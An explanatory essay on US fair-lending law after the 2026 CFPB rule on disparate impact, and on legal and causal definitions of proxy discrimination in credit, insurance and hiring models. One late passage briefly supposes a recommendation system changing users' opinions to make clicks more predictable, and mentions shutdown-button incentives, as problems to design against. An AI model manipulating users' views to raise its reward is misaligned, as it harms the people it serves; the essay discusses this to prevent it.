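A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or notice of the right to request them. Under Regulation B, the lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. It may cite only reasons it actually considered and, if it uses a scoring system, only factors that the system scored. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

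The commentary also describes ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose those people averaged 35 points for repayment history, 18 for time in their current job and 25 for income, and a refused applicant got 15, 10 and 24. The shortfalls are 20, 8 and 1, so the lender would cite repayment history and time in the job.

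In effect, the law requires lenders to state the reasons that actually determined their decisions. Lenders can easily do this when a score is a sum of points. In a neural network, the influence of one factor can depend on all the others, so there may be no separate points to compare, and the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution. Even if the notice is accurate, a lender that cites length of residence does not have to explain why it affects the risk, and the applicant cannot tell from the notice whether most of the people excluded by this factor belong to one ethnic group.

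### The 2026 change in US credit law

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The CFPB replaced that statement with one that ECOA does not provide for the effects test, in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. Under the new commentary, neutral criteria are unlawful only when they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics.

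The dispute over whether ECOA covers disparate impact is mainly about the Act's wording. It bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other listed grounds. The CFPB contrasts this with the Fair Housing Act, which also bans acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home and so refers to consequences. Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself, and that a 1976 Senate report said courts could consider the effects of lenders' practices. The CFPB considers the report too weak to outweigh the text. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. Two federal appeals courts have found that the Act covers disparate impact, and two have assumed so without deciding. The CFPB objects that none of them analysed the wording closely.

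The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear liability for disparities will start considering race to even out their results, which would itself be disparate treatment. Critics among the roughly 64,500 commenters on the proposal answered that the agency had given no example of a lender doing this. They also argued that disparate impact is especially important for AI models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB replied that the law still covers proxies and pretexts, that the effects test could burden AI developers, and that any remaining gap was Congress's choice.

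The FTC followed in August with its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, which announced that the commission would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context. The commission still intends to pursue disparate treatment in lending, and the statement quotes Justice Alito's remark that federal judges have decades of experience "sniffing out pretext". The commission says it also agreed to modify obligations from earlier cases against two car-dealer groups and a person formerly associated with a third.

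Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Supreme Court upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that the Act covers mortgages, home-equity loans and loans for home improvement. State law may apply to credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* gives New York and Illinois as examples, and notes that New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of its own rule on the day the federal rule appeared. Lenders' duty to give reasons for refusing credit is unchanged.

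Courts may still strike down the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance had already sued in Washington, and on 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed a second challenge in federal court in Boston. Rouzer (2026) announced that suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that represents the plaintiffs. Borrowers can also sue lenders directly under ECOA. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

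While the rule stands, the reasons a lender acted on matter more in credit cases. Previously, a borrower could point to unequal refusal rates and argue that the lender had no adequate justification or had ignored a fairer alternative. Under the CFPB's reading, a borrower has to show that a forbidden ground influenced the decision, or that someone chose a neutral criterion because of whom it would exclude. Refusal rates can still be evidence of this, but the CFPB left it to the courts to decide whether a statistical imbalance alone could ever be enough.

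### Whose intention counts when a model finds the proxy?

Intent is easy to identify when a manager adds postcode to a loan formula to keep Black applicants out. But a training procedure can give weight to postcode without anyone asking for it. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, 2016) argues that disparate-treatment law does little about discrimination that a model learns accidentally from its data, although it does cover people who use a model to mask deliberate discrimination.

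Applied to the hypothetical lender, the current rules give roughly these results:

| How postcode came to affect refusals | ECOA, as the CFPB now reads it | Laws that still cover disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| A manager added it to exclude Black applicants | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| A manager added it to predict defaults, and it excludes more Black applicants | Lawful | Unlawful unless the lender can justify it and no fairer alternative would do |
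| Training gave it weight and nobody noticed | Lawful | As above |
| The lender discovered the effect and kept the model for its accuracy | Probably lawful | As above |

The last row depends on the difference between knowing about an effect and intending it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that preferred veterans for state jobs. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men, so the legislators must have known that the law would disadvantage women. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that intent requires choosing a policy "because of" its harmful effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but a lender who keeps a biased model for its accuracy could make the same argument.

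If, after the discovery, engineers offered an equally accurate model that relied less on postcode and a manager refused it without explanation, a court might still infer that the manager wanted the exclusion. Such alternatives may be common. D'Amour and colleagues studied language models that had about the same accuracy but differed widely in how much they relied on gender. Under the laws that still recognise disparate impact, such an alternative can defeat the lender's defence of business necessity without proof of intent. This matters because, as Barocas and Selbst point out, that defence may be easy to establish for a model built to find factors that predict the outcome.

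Another possibility is to look for the intention in the training data. Suppose the model learned from the past decisions of a prejudiced loan officer. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors who resented an army reservist's military duties reported him for misconduct, and their report led an executive who did not share their hostility to dismiss him. The Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable in such cases. The loan officer's prejudice similarly affects new applicants through the model. But *Staub* required the supervisor to have intended the harm that followed, and a loan officer who refused someone in 2015 did not intend to harm people applying in 2026.

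One way to test the model itself, suggested by *Bostock*, is to change the applicant's race and see whether the output changes. A model that does not take race as an input, such as the postcode model, will always pass. Testing for disparities across many applicants is also difficult, because outside mortgage lending US lenders generally may not ask about race. Analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses, a method that the FTC criticises as unreliable. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using such estimates to check their own compliance, but it declined to add that assurance to the rule.

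## When is a correlated feature evidence, and when is it a proxy?

Suppose the lender makes race a forbidden ground and deletes it from the application data. The model still has each applicant's postcode, which in a segregated city is a good guide to race. People in one postcode may default more often because of something about the place, such as layoffs at a large local employer, and then the postcode is evidence about repayment. But if the postcode predicts defaults only because it indicates an applicant's race, it is a proxy. It can also be partly evidence and partly a proxy.

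### Why deleting the attribute fails

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, notes that few researchers favour "blindness", the deletion of a protected attribute, because a model can effectively recreate the attribute from other features. For example, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, deleted gender from census records of about 48,000 people. They then trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases using a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict who earned more than $50,000. The tree's first test used relationship status, which had values including "husband" and "wife".

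A lender could delete that column too, but a combination of features can reveal what none of them reveals alone. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a boys' school that started admitting girls in a particular year. The school now has plenty of female graduates, but every graduate above a certain age is male.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that deleting the obvious proxies leads a model to use less obvious ones. Training will favour substitutes for race as long as race would help to predict loan defaults and the permitted features don't capture the same information more directly.

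More data can sometimes solve the problem. If one group defaults more often only because its members have smaller savings, a lender that records savings gains nothing by guessing an applicant's group. But when the attribute itself causes the outcome, as a gene can cause a disease, there may be no other data that can replace it. Prince and Schwarcz suggest, as one remedy, listing the permitted grounds and forbidding the rest.

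### Association, influence and intention

Tschantz compares definitions of a proxy from law and computer science. Some depend on statistical association, some on causal influence and some on intention.

Under the simplest statistical definition, any feature that correlates with a protected attribute is a proxy for it. This definition covers almost everything in a loan application, since most facts about people correlate at least weakly with race. The correlation also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with the attribute worldwide, a strong one in the US, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta.

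A strong correlation with race isn't enough to make a feature a proxy for race. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia.

Causal definitions require the model to use the feature. Some apply the counterfactual test to check this, while others rely on causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what. The requirement excludes features that the model ignores, but not the sickle-cell test, which strongly influences the prediction.

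Datta and colleagues say a model makes "proxy use" of an attribute if some intermediate step in its calculation both predicts the attribute and influences the output. They look for such steps in the model's code because outputs alone may not reveal them.

For example, one bank approves applicants from two postcodes, one mostly white and one mostly Black, so its approvals are not associated with race. Another bank favours mostly white postcodes but hides this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably decline. Its offers are not associated with race either, but one step in its calculation still sorts applicants into mostly white and mostly Black postcodes.

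Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based only on the relation between inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable conditions:

- A model that is influenced by the attribute itself makes proxy use of it.
- Replacing an input with a perfect prediction of it from the other inputs does not remove proxy use.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are independent of the attribute does not make proxy use of it.

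Their own definition therefore depends on how the calculation is laid out, so two models that always give the same outputs can get different verdicts.

The definition also does not determine whether a proxy use is wrong. Datta and colleagues leave that to human judgment. When they trained a decision tree on Japanese credit data without gender, its first split was on whether the applicant was jobless. Joblessness had some association with gender, but a lender might defend using it as relevant to repayment.

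Definitions based on intention count a feature as a proxy only if someone chose it because of its link with the attribute. The standard example is redlining. When US law barred banks and insurers from considering race, many refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods instead. But a trained model can rely on a proxy that nobody intended. Tschantz concludes that writers on the subject seem to treat intention as making proxy discrimination worse, not as a requirement for it.

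### Why does the feature predict the outcome?

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that burdens a protected group and is useful at least partly because of that burden. In statistical terms, the feature predicts the outcome because it correlates with a protected attribute that predicts the outcome. It should therefore lose some or all of its predictive power once the model also includes that attribute.

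They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the model included each applicant's genetic risk, membership would probably no longer predict claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic information.

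Membership also correlates with race, and the higher price would fall mainly on Black customers. But membership would probably predict claims just as well in a model that knew each applicant's race. By this standard it is not a proxy for race, though using it may still have a disparate impact. The sickle-cell test is not a proxy either, because it predicts the disease among people of the same race.

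An auditor can apply the test by training the model with and without the attribute and comparing how much weight it gives the feature. Tschantz warns that this can mislead when the feature and the attribute predict the outcome equally well. Some training methods then split the weight equally between them, as happened with repayment history and postcode in the lender's first model. Either one will look like a proxy for the other, depending on which the auditor starts with.

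### Splitting a postcode's effect

A hypothetical city has two groups of equal size, *a* and *b*. In postcode 1, the risk of default is 10% for group *a* and 20% for group *b*. Living in postcode 2 adds 4 percentage points to the risk for both groups. Postcode 1 is home to 80% of group *a* and 20% of group *b*, and everyone else lives in postcode 2.

| | Postcode 1 | Postcode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for group *a* | 10% | 14% |
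| Risk for group *b* | 20% | 24% |
| Share of residents in group *a* | 80% | 20% |
| Prediction of a model blind to group | 12% | 22% |
| Prediction averaged over groups | 15% | 19% |

Let *m*(*x*, *d*) be the risk for someone in postcode *x* and group *d*. A model that knows only the postcode predicts the average risk of the people who live there:

blind(*x*) = Σ *m*(*x*, *d*) · *P*(*d* | *x*)

The sum runs over the groups, and *P*(*d* | *x*) is group *d*'s share of the residents of postcode *x*. The prediction is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12% in postcode 1, and 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 24% = 22% in postcode 2. The predictions differ by 10 points, although living in postcode 2 adds only 4 points to anyone's risk. The other 6 points arise because the model, in effect, uses the postcode to estimate each applicant's group.

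To remove the guess, the lender can replace each group's share of the postcode with its share of the whole population, *P*(*d*):

*h*(*x*) = Σ *m*(*x*, *d*) · *P*(*d*)

Each group makes up half the population, so the predictions become 15% and 19%. The gap between them was originally 10 points, so 4 of those points were evidence and 6 were proxy.

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a correction of this kind. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes its formula as essentially the same and justifies it using probability theory. *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2024) calls a related method "mistaken identity" because the decision-maker has to act as if everyone had the same blended group identity.

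A blind model can also hide evidence. If the groups swapped postcodes, so that 80% of group *b* lived in postcode 1, the blind model would predict 18% for postcode 1 and 16% for postcode 2, making postcode 2 look safer even though living there still adds 4 points to everyone's risk. The averaged predictions would remain 15% and 19%. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the two methods agree when group makes no difference to risk once the postcode is known.

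The correction makes the predictions less accurate. In the original city, the blind predictions differ from people's actual risks by 3.2 points on average, and the corrected predictions by 5 points. But a lender that banned postcodes would have to predict 17% for everyone, and its average error would be 6.2 points. Pope and Sydnor emphasise this comparison, since their method is meant to preserve more accuracy than a ban on contentious features.

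After the correction, group *b* still has a higher average predicted risk, at 18.2% against 15.8%, because more of its members live in the riskier postcode. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) shows that a price can be free of proxy discrimination and still fail the three most popular tests of fairness between groups.

The correction may not change any decisions either. A lender that refuses applicants with a predicted risk above 16% would refuse everyone in postcode 2 under both methods. With a limit of 20%, the lender would refuse them only if it used the blind model.

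The correction can also change the average prediction, although the lender's stays at 17% because group and postcode each add a fixed number of points. In a small health-insurance example from Lindholm and colleagues, 85% of the smokers are women, and women claim more often than men. The correction lowers the predicted claim rate for smokers from 0.229 to 0.200, but it also lowers the predicted total from 112 claims, the actual number, to about 111. An insurer would have to adjust its prices or the weights on each group to cover the difference.

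A bigger practical obstacle is that the lender needs data on the group membership of past borrowers, though not of new applicants, to estimate *m*(*x*, *d*). Rules that stop lenders from asking about race therefore also make it harder to remove the influence of race. The remaining 4 points are evidence only with respect to the groups in the calculation, and they could still be a proxy for something it left out, such as age.

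### Race in kidney formulas

Doctors often estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. In the studies behind it, Black participants had better measured kidney function than other people of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level.

When estimates of kidney function were adjusted for race, the protected attribute was itself a proxy for unmeasured factors that affect creatinine. The adjustment improved predictions on average, but it could delay treatment. US patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or below, and the adjustment raised an estimate of 18 for a Black patient to about 21.

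In 2021 a US task force of kidney specialists recommended a new formula without race. The formula tends to slightly underestimate kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimate it in others. An underestimate can also cause harm, for example if a doctor withholds a drug or reduces the dose. Also measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, makes the race-free estimates more accurate. This replaces a crude stand-in with a more direct measurement, as recording an applicant's savings does.

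### A women's college on a CV

An experimental hiring model at Amazon, trained on ten years of mostly male CVs, learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon abandoned the project.

Datta and colleagues' measure of association would give such a college a score close to 0. The measure runs from 0 for no association to 1 for two features that perfectly predict each other, and it counts prediction in both directions. If half of all applicants are women and 2% of the women attended the college, the score is below 0.01, because knowing that an applicant is a woman barely helps predict whether she went there. The postcode in the lender's city scores higher, at 0.16, even though a penalty for attending the college would fall only on women.

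British law handles this case better. As Weerts and colleagues explain, its courts look at whether everyone a criterion disadvantages has the protected characteristic, even if the criterion doesn't affect most people with that characteristic. By that standard, the penalty would probably be direct discrimination.

To apply Prince and Schwarcz's test, the employer would compare the college's graduates with women from other colleges. If both groups do equally well at work, the college has no predictive value of its own. If the college's graduates do worse in programming jobs because it doesn't teach programming, the college is evidence, though the employer could check for programming courses directly.

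The averaging formula doesn't work here because it requires the job performance of men who attended the college, and no men did. Lindholm and colleagues discuss the same problem with a girls' college in insurance data. An insurer can drop the college from the model or assume that gender makes the same difference at every college, but it has no data to test that assumption.

### A dialect in a prompt

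Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than they did speakers of standard American English. The models were not given the speakers' race, only text written in each dialect.

A lender shouldn't want its model to ignore dialect entirely. In African American English, "I been paid that off", with the stress on "been", means that the applicant paid the debt long ago, which a model that doesn't recognise the dialect might miss. Dialect is therefore evidence of what an applicant means, but it becomes a proxy if the model also treats the applicant as less reliable because of it.

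Deleting the dialect would remove both uses. A better rule would let the dialect influence only how the model interprets the text. The lender could check this with the counterfactual test, by rewriting applications in standard English without changing their meaning.

The definition of proxy use fits this case in principle, because a model could interpret a sentence and judge its writer in separate steps of its calculation. But Datta and colleagues applied their method to much simpler models, such as decision trees, and left deep neural networks to future work. Removing a concept from a language model's internals requires other techniques.

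### Accurate evidence and past injustice

Under the averaging method, a feature is acceptable to the extent that it predicts the outcome within each group. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, objects that a feature can be accurate and relevant because of an earlier injustice. One of her examples is Amy, whose partner abuses her. Victims of abuse are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets prices by risk will charge Amy more. The price is accurate, but it adds a financial harm to the harm her abuser has already done.

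Hellman calls this compounding injustice, which means taking an injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the resulting harm worse. In another example, Darnell wants a mortgage but has a low salary because employers discriminated against him. A lender that refuses him because of his salary extends the effects of that discrimination from his work to his housing. Salary need not be a proxy for race here, since it could predict defaults equally well among people of the same race. In the lender's city, the same objection applies to the 4 points of evidence if postcode 2 is riskier because the government unjustly neglected it.

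The data are already correct, so better data would not resolve this objection. But Hellman presents compounding injustice as a reason against a decision, which other reasons can outweigh, not as a ban on using such evidence.

One competing reason is accuracy. A lender that ignored salaries would approve more loans that default and would have to recover the losses from other borrowers. In insurance, Lindholm and colleagues note that ignoring relevant characteristics can make some customers subsidise others and so lead to adverse selection, where low-risk customers leave because they are paying too much.

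Ignoring the evidence can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. If Darnell gets a mortgage he can't afford, he may lose both the house and his deposit. A hospital that stopped using the sickle-cell test because its results correlate with race would mainly harm Black patients.

These replies are less convincing in Amy's case. An insurer that ignores the abuse does not expose her to a debt she can't pay, and it can spread the cost over its other customers. In Darnell's case, the lender could look for evidence less distorted by employers' discrimination. Years of paying rent on time, for instance, may show that he can afford a mortgage with the same monthly payment, even if a model that relied mainly on salary would reject him.

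## Can permitted reasons be defined with causal graphs?

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the 4,321 women. Each department chose its own students, and in the six largest departments the men's advantage mostly disappears:

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women who applied | Men who applied |
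|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, yet the six together admitted about 44% of the men and 30% of the women. Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to department A or B, which accepted most of their applicants.

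In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each factor to every factor it directly influences. A graph for Berkeley could have arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex to admission. Sex then has two paths to admission, one direct and one through the choice of department.

The arrows in the graph represent equations. One gives an applicant's department as a function of sex and unlisted causes, and another gives the decision as a function of sex, department and unlisted causes. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. For example, do(department = A) means sending everyone to department A. This differs from looking only at the people who applied to A, who may have had unusual reasons for choosing it.

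*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching example based on a 1975 analysis by Peter Bickel and colleagues, includes a calculation that approximates an intervention on department. The calculation keeps each department's admission rates but spreads men and women across the six departments in the same proportions. The overall admission rates become 39% for men and 43% for women.

The calculation predicts the effect of an intervention only if the people sent to a new department would have been admitted at the same rate as those who applied there. The figures also leave out applicants' qualifications. If the women who applied to department A were much stronger candidates than the men, even an 82% admission rate for women could conceal discrimination against them.

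### Two rules about paths

Even if the graph is right and sex affects admission only through the choice of department, someone still has to decide whether that path is acceptable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a factor a "resolving variable" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if any path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, only a direct arrow from sex to admission would be unresolved discrimination.

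Kilbertus and colleagues' other definition starts from the opposite presumption and allows every path from the attribute to the decision except those that run through a factor someone has labelled a proxy. They describe the two approaches as the viewpoints of a sceptic and of someone more benevolent.

Suppose the hypothetical lender names repayment history as a resolving variable and postcode as a proxy. Race also influences what type of phone people own, which the lender has not considered, but it does not influence typing errors.

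| Path to the decision | Rule against unresolved discrimination | Rule against paths through proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Race → repayment history → decision | Allowed | Allowed |
| Race → postcode → decision | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Race → type of phone → decision | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Typing error → decision | Allowed | Allowed |

The rule against unresolved discrimination resembles a list of permitted grounds, like the one in British dismissal law, and the rule about proxies resembles a list of forbidden grounds, like Title VII. The two rules give different results for the phone because it is on neither list. The comparison with permitted grounds is inexact because both rules restrict only the influence of race. A model may therefore penalise typing errors under either rule, whereas a true list of permitted grounds would forbid this.

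Banning every path through a proxy can be stricter than necessary, because the effects of different paths may cancel out. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore say that a model has no proxy discrimination if intervening on the proxy *P* does not change the distribution of the model's output *R*:

*P*(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = *P*(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′)) for all values *p* and *p*′

Deleting the postcode column may not achieve this. Suppose high rents in the south leave people there with $3,000 less in savings than they would have in the north, and the lender's model adds 2 points for every $1,000 saved. Living in the south lowers an applicant's score by 6 points, even though the model never receives the postcode. To cancel the effect, the lender has to give the model the postcode and have it add 6 points for southern applicants. A ban on using postcodes would prevent this correction.

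### Counterfactual fairness

Both rules concern the paths in a graph. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, instead ask what would have happened to a particular person. Let *A* be the protected attribute, *X* the person's other recorded features, and *U* the background causes that nobody recorded. Let *Ŷ*(*a*, *U*) be the prediction the model would make if an intervention set the attribute to *a*. The model is counterfactually fair if

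*P*(*Ŷ*(*a*, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ*(*a*′, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every prediction *y* and every alternative value *a*′. In words, given everything we know about this person, the model would have been just as likely to make each prediction if the person had belonged to another group. The intervention also changes whatever the attribute influences, so an applicant of another race might have had a different postcode, school or salary.

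One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars more than other people do, but they drive no more aggressively. Suppose a driver's liking for red is *X* = *A* + *U*, where *A* is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and *U* is aggressiveness. The test has three steps:

1. Infer the background causes. A member of the group with *X* = 3 must have *U* = 2.
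2. Change the attribute from 1 to 0.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. The driver's liking for red falls to 2, while aggressiveness stays at 2.

A price based on *X* alone would fall from 3 to 2, so it is counterfactually unfair even though the insurer never considers race. A price based on *X* − *A* would stay at 2, but the insurer has to use race to remove its influence.

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only factors that the attribute does not influence, but there may be hardly any. When Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of US law students, they assumed that race and sex influenced both earlier grades and entrance-test scores. They therefore based their predictions on an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. These predictions were modestly less accurate than those of a model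 that used every feature, including race and sex (the typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873), but they are fair only if the assumptions about the causes of grades are correct.

Under counterfactual fairness, Berkeley's departments would have had to do more than many people would accept. A woman rejected by department F might have applied to department A and got in if she had been a man. Her rejection is then counterfactually unfair, even if F ignored her sex. To comply, F would have to compensate her for having chosen F.

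Kusner and colleagues use this case to motivate a path-specific version of their definition. Someone first marks the unfair paths. The test then changes the attribute but keeps features that are on none of those paths at their actual values. If only the direct arrow from sex to admission is unfair, the test compares the woman with a man who also applied to F. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that judging every path separately is more thorough than labelling a few factors, but they consider it tedious in practice.

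### What does an objective reward a model for noticing?

These definitions all test an existing model. Developers can also use causal graphs before the model exists, to find out whether their chosen objective would push it towards acting on a forbidden ground. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds to the graph an agent's decision and its utility, which is the quantity the agent tries to maximise. A policy is a rule for choosing decisions from what the agent observes. A policy responds to a factor if some intervention on that factor would change the decision, and a factor has a response incentive if *every* optimal policy responds to it.

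In their example, a university wants to predict applicants' grades, and its model observes each applicant's gender and high school. Race influences which school people attend, and the school affects their education and hence their grades. Gender has no effect on grades. To see which factors could have a response incentive, one deletes the arrow into the decision from any observation that would not help the agent if it already had the others. Here, that removes the arrow from gender. A factor can have a response incentive only if a path still leads from it to the decision, such as the path from race through high school.

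Suppose graduates of one school average 70, graduates of the other average 60, and the university rewards accurate predictions. Every optimal model will predict 70 for applicants from the first school and 60 for those from the second. If an applicant would have attended the other school had their race been different, their prediction would have differed by 10 points. Everitt and colleagues prove that a protected attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair. In this graph, withholding the school's name from the model removes the incentive.

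A response incentive can also be desirable. Developers may want an AI system to have one for its shutdown button, so that it stops when someone presses it.

However, a factor without a response incentive can still influence a trained model. In the lender's original records, repayment history and postcode always agreed. Postcode had no response incentive because a model could be optimal using history alone, but the postcode model was equally optimal, and training might have produced it. The method can therefore identify an objective that forces every optimal model to respond to a forbidden factor, but it cannot guarantee that a trained model will ignore such factors.

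### Which outcomes is an agent trying to bring about?

Some restrictions concern an agent's aims. The operator of a social network may want its recommendation system to respond to users' opinions but not to change those opinions to make users click more predictably. Such a rule needs a definition of what a system is trying to do.

The simple test from Ward and colleagues is whether another action would have been just as good if the outcome had been guaranteed. This test fails when an agent has several reasons. In one of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose these benefits are worth 9, 8 and 7 points to her, and the donation costs her 10. Donating gives her 24 − 10 = 14 points.

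If the charity's beneficiaries were certain to get help anyway, keeping her money would give her only 9 points, so she would still donate. By the simple test, she did not intend to help anyone. The test gives the same result for each of the other two benefits. But if any two of the three benefits were guaranteed, keeping her money would give her at least 15 points, and she would no longer have a reason to donate.

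The full definition therefore considers sets of outcomes. Let π be the agent's actual policy and π′ an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes in a set *Y* if

*E*(utility | π) ≤ *E*(utility | π′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π)

and no smaller part of *Y* would be enough. *E* is the expected value. For Alice, fixing her reputation and the tax deduction gives 14 ≤ 15, and fixing either one alone is not enough, so she intended both. Another pair shows that she intended to help people. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter, which is worth nothing to her. The newsletter is a side effect, because adding it to a pair would make the set larger than necessary. When luck plays a part, the definition also picks out the circumstances in which the agent intended each outcome.

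Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph contains a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility. This suggests that removing every such path would rule out a forbidden aim. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommendation system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase the system's reward. But the separate model must not have been trained on clicks that earlier posts influenced, and the system might still change people's opinions as a side effect.

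### Who decides which paths are fair?

The mathematics does not determine which variables are resolving. Kusner and colleagues treat department choice at Berkeley as acceptable on the assumption that applicants chose freely. Bickel and colleagues also thought the admissions committees were broadly fair, but wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded fields. Someone who accepts their account could draw the same graph and refuse to call department choice resolving.

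People who agree about a path may still disagree about how to correct for it. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) imagines Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 who applies for a job. Judging whether the employer treated him fairly requires comparing him with a white counterpart, who could have the same 3.7, a 3.9 to reflect the gap between Black and white students at Jamal's school, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby to reflect the national gap. All three comparisons are based on facts, but the facts do not determine which one is fair. The essay argues that if the chosen paths led to a result we thought unjust, we would change the paths, so the causal analysis adds little to our moral judgment.

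That conclusion is too strong. Any rule about permitted reasons requires a moral judgment, and legislators make one when they list forbidden grounds. Once someone has made that judgment, the graph can reveal consequences they might not have foreseen, such as the need to give a model the postcode to cancel the postcode's effect. People often revise general principles after considering particular cases. The revision is still informative, because a lender that relabels a path to fix one decision has to accept what the new label implies for every other applicant.

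### Can sex change while everything else stays the same?

Causal graphs assume modularity, which means that an intervention can change one part of a system without changing the other causal relations. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption fails for sex and race. They compare sex with religion. Believing in the resurrection of Christ is part of what being Catholic is, not an effect of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, Catholicism would be a different religion and might have different effects.

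In the same way, they argue, being a woman is a social status partly made up of patterns that appear as effects in the Berkeley graph, such as who gets encouraged to study mathematics. If men and women applied to the same departments, sex would no longer mean what it means now. The result of that imagined intervention may therefore be of little use in judging whether Berkeley actually discriminated.

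Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that rejecting applicants because they have attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not be the distinctive wrong that people object to in sex discrimination. It could become that kind of wrong if society steered people with attached earlobes away from certain careers. On their view, the direct arrow from sex to admission matters morally because of the wider social pattern, which the graph splits off into separate paths. They would like researchers to diagram what makes up a social category as well as what it causes.

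Kusner and colleagues had already responded to the related claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They regard an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower ones, some of which are feasible, such as randomising the names on job applications. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly recommend intervening on proxies such as names rather than on race itself.

This reply works well for the narrow question of whether a factor influenced a model. A lender can change the name or postcode in a file without a theory of race. The reply works less well for counterfactual fairness, which requires an account of the life an applicant would have led as a member of another group. It also does not answer the moral point. Swapping names may show that a name changed the decision, but people need to understand what names signify in their society to see why that is worse than a middle initial changing it.

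### Which arrows can anyone test?

A verdict based on the wrong graph may be wrong. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even after someone has chosen the resolving variables, data on people's attributes, features and outcomes cannot in general establish whether the most accurate model exhibits unresolved discrimination, because different graphs can produce identical data.

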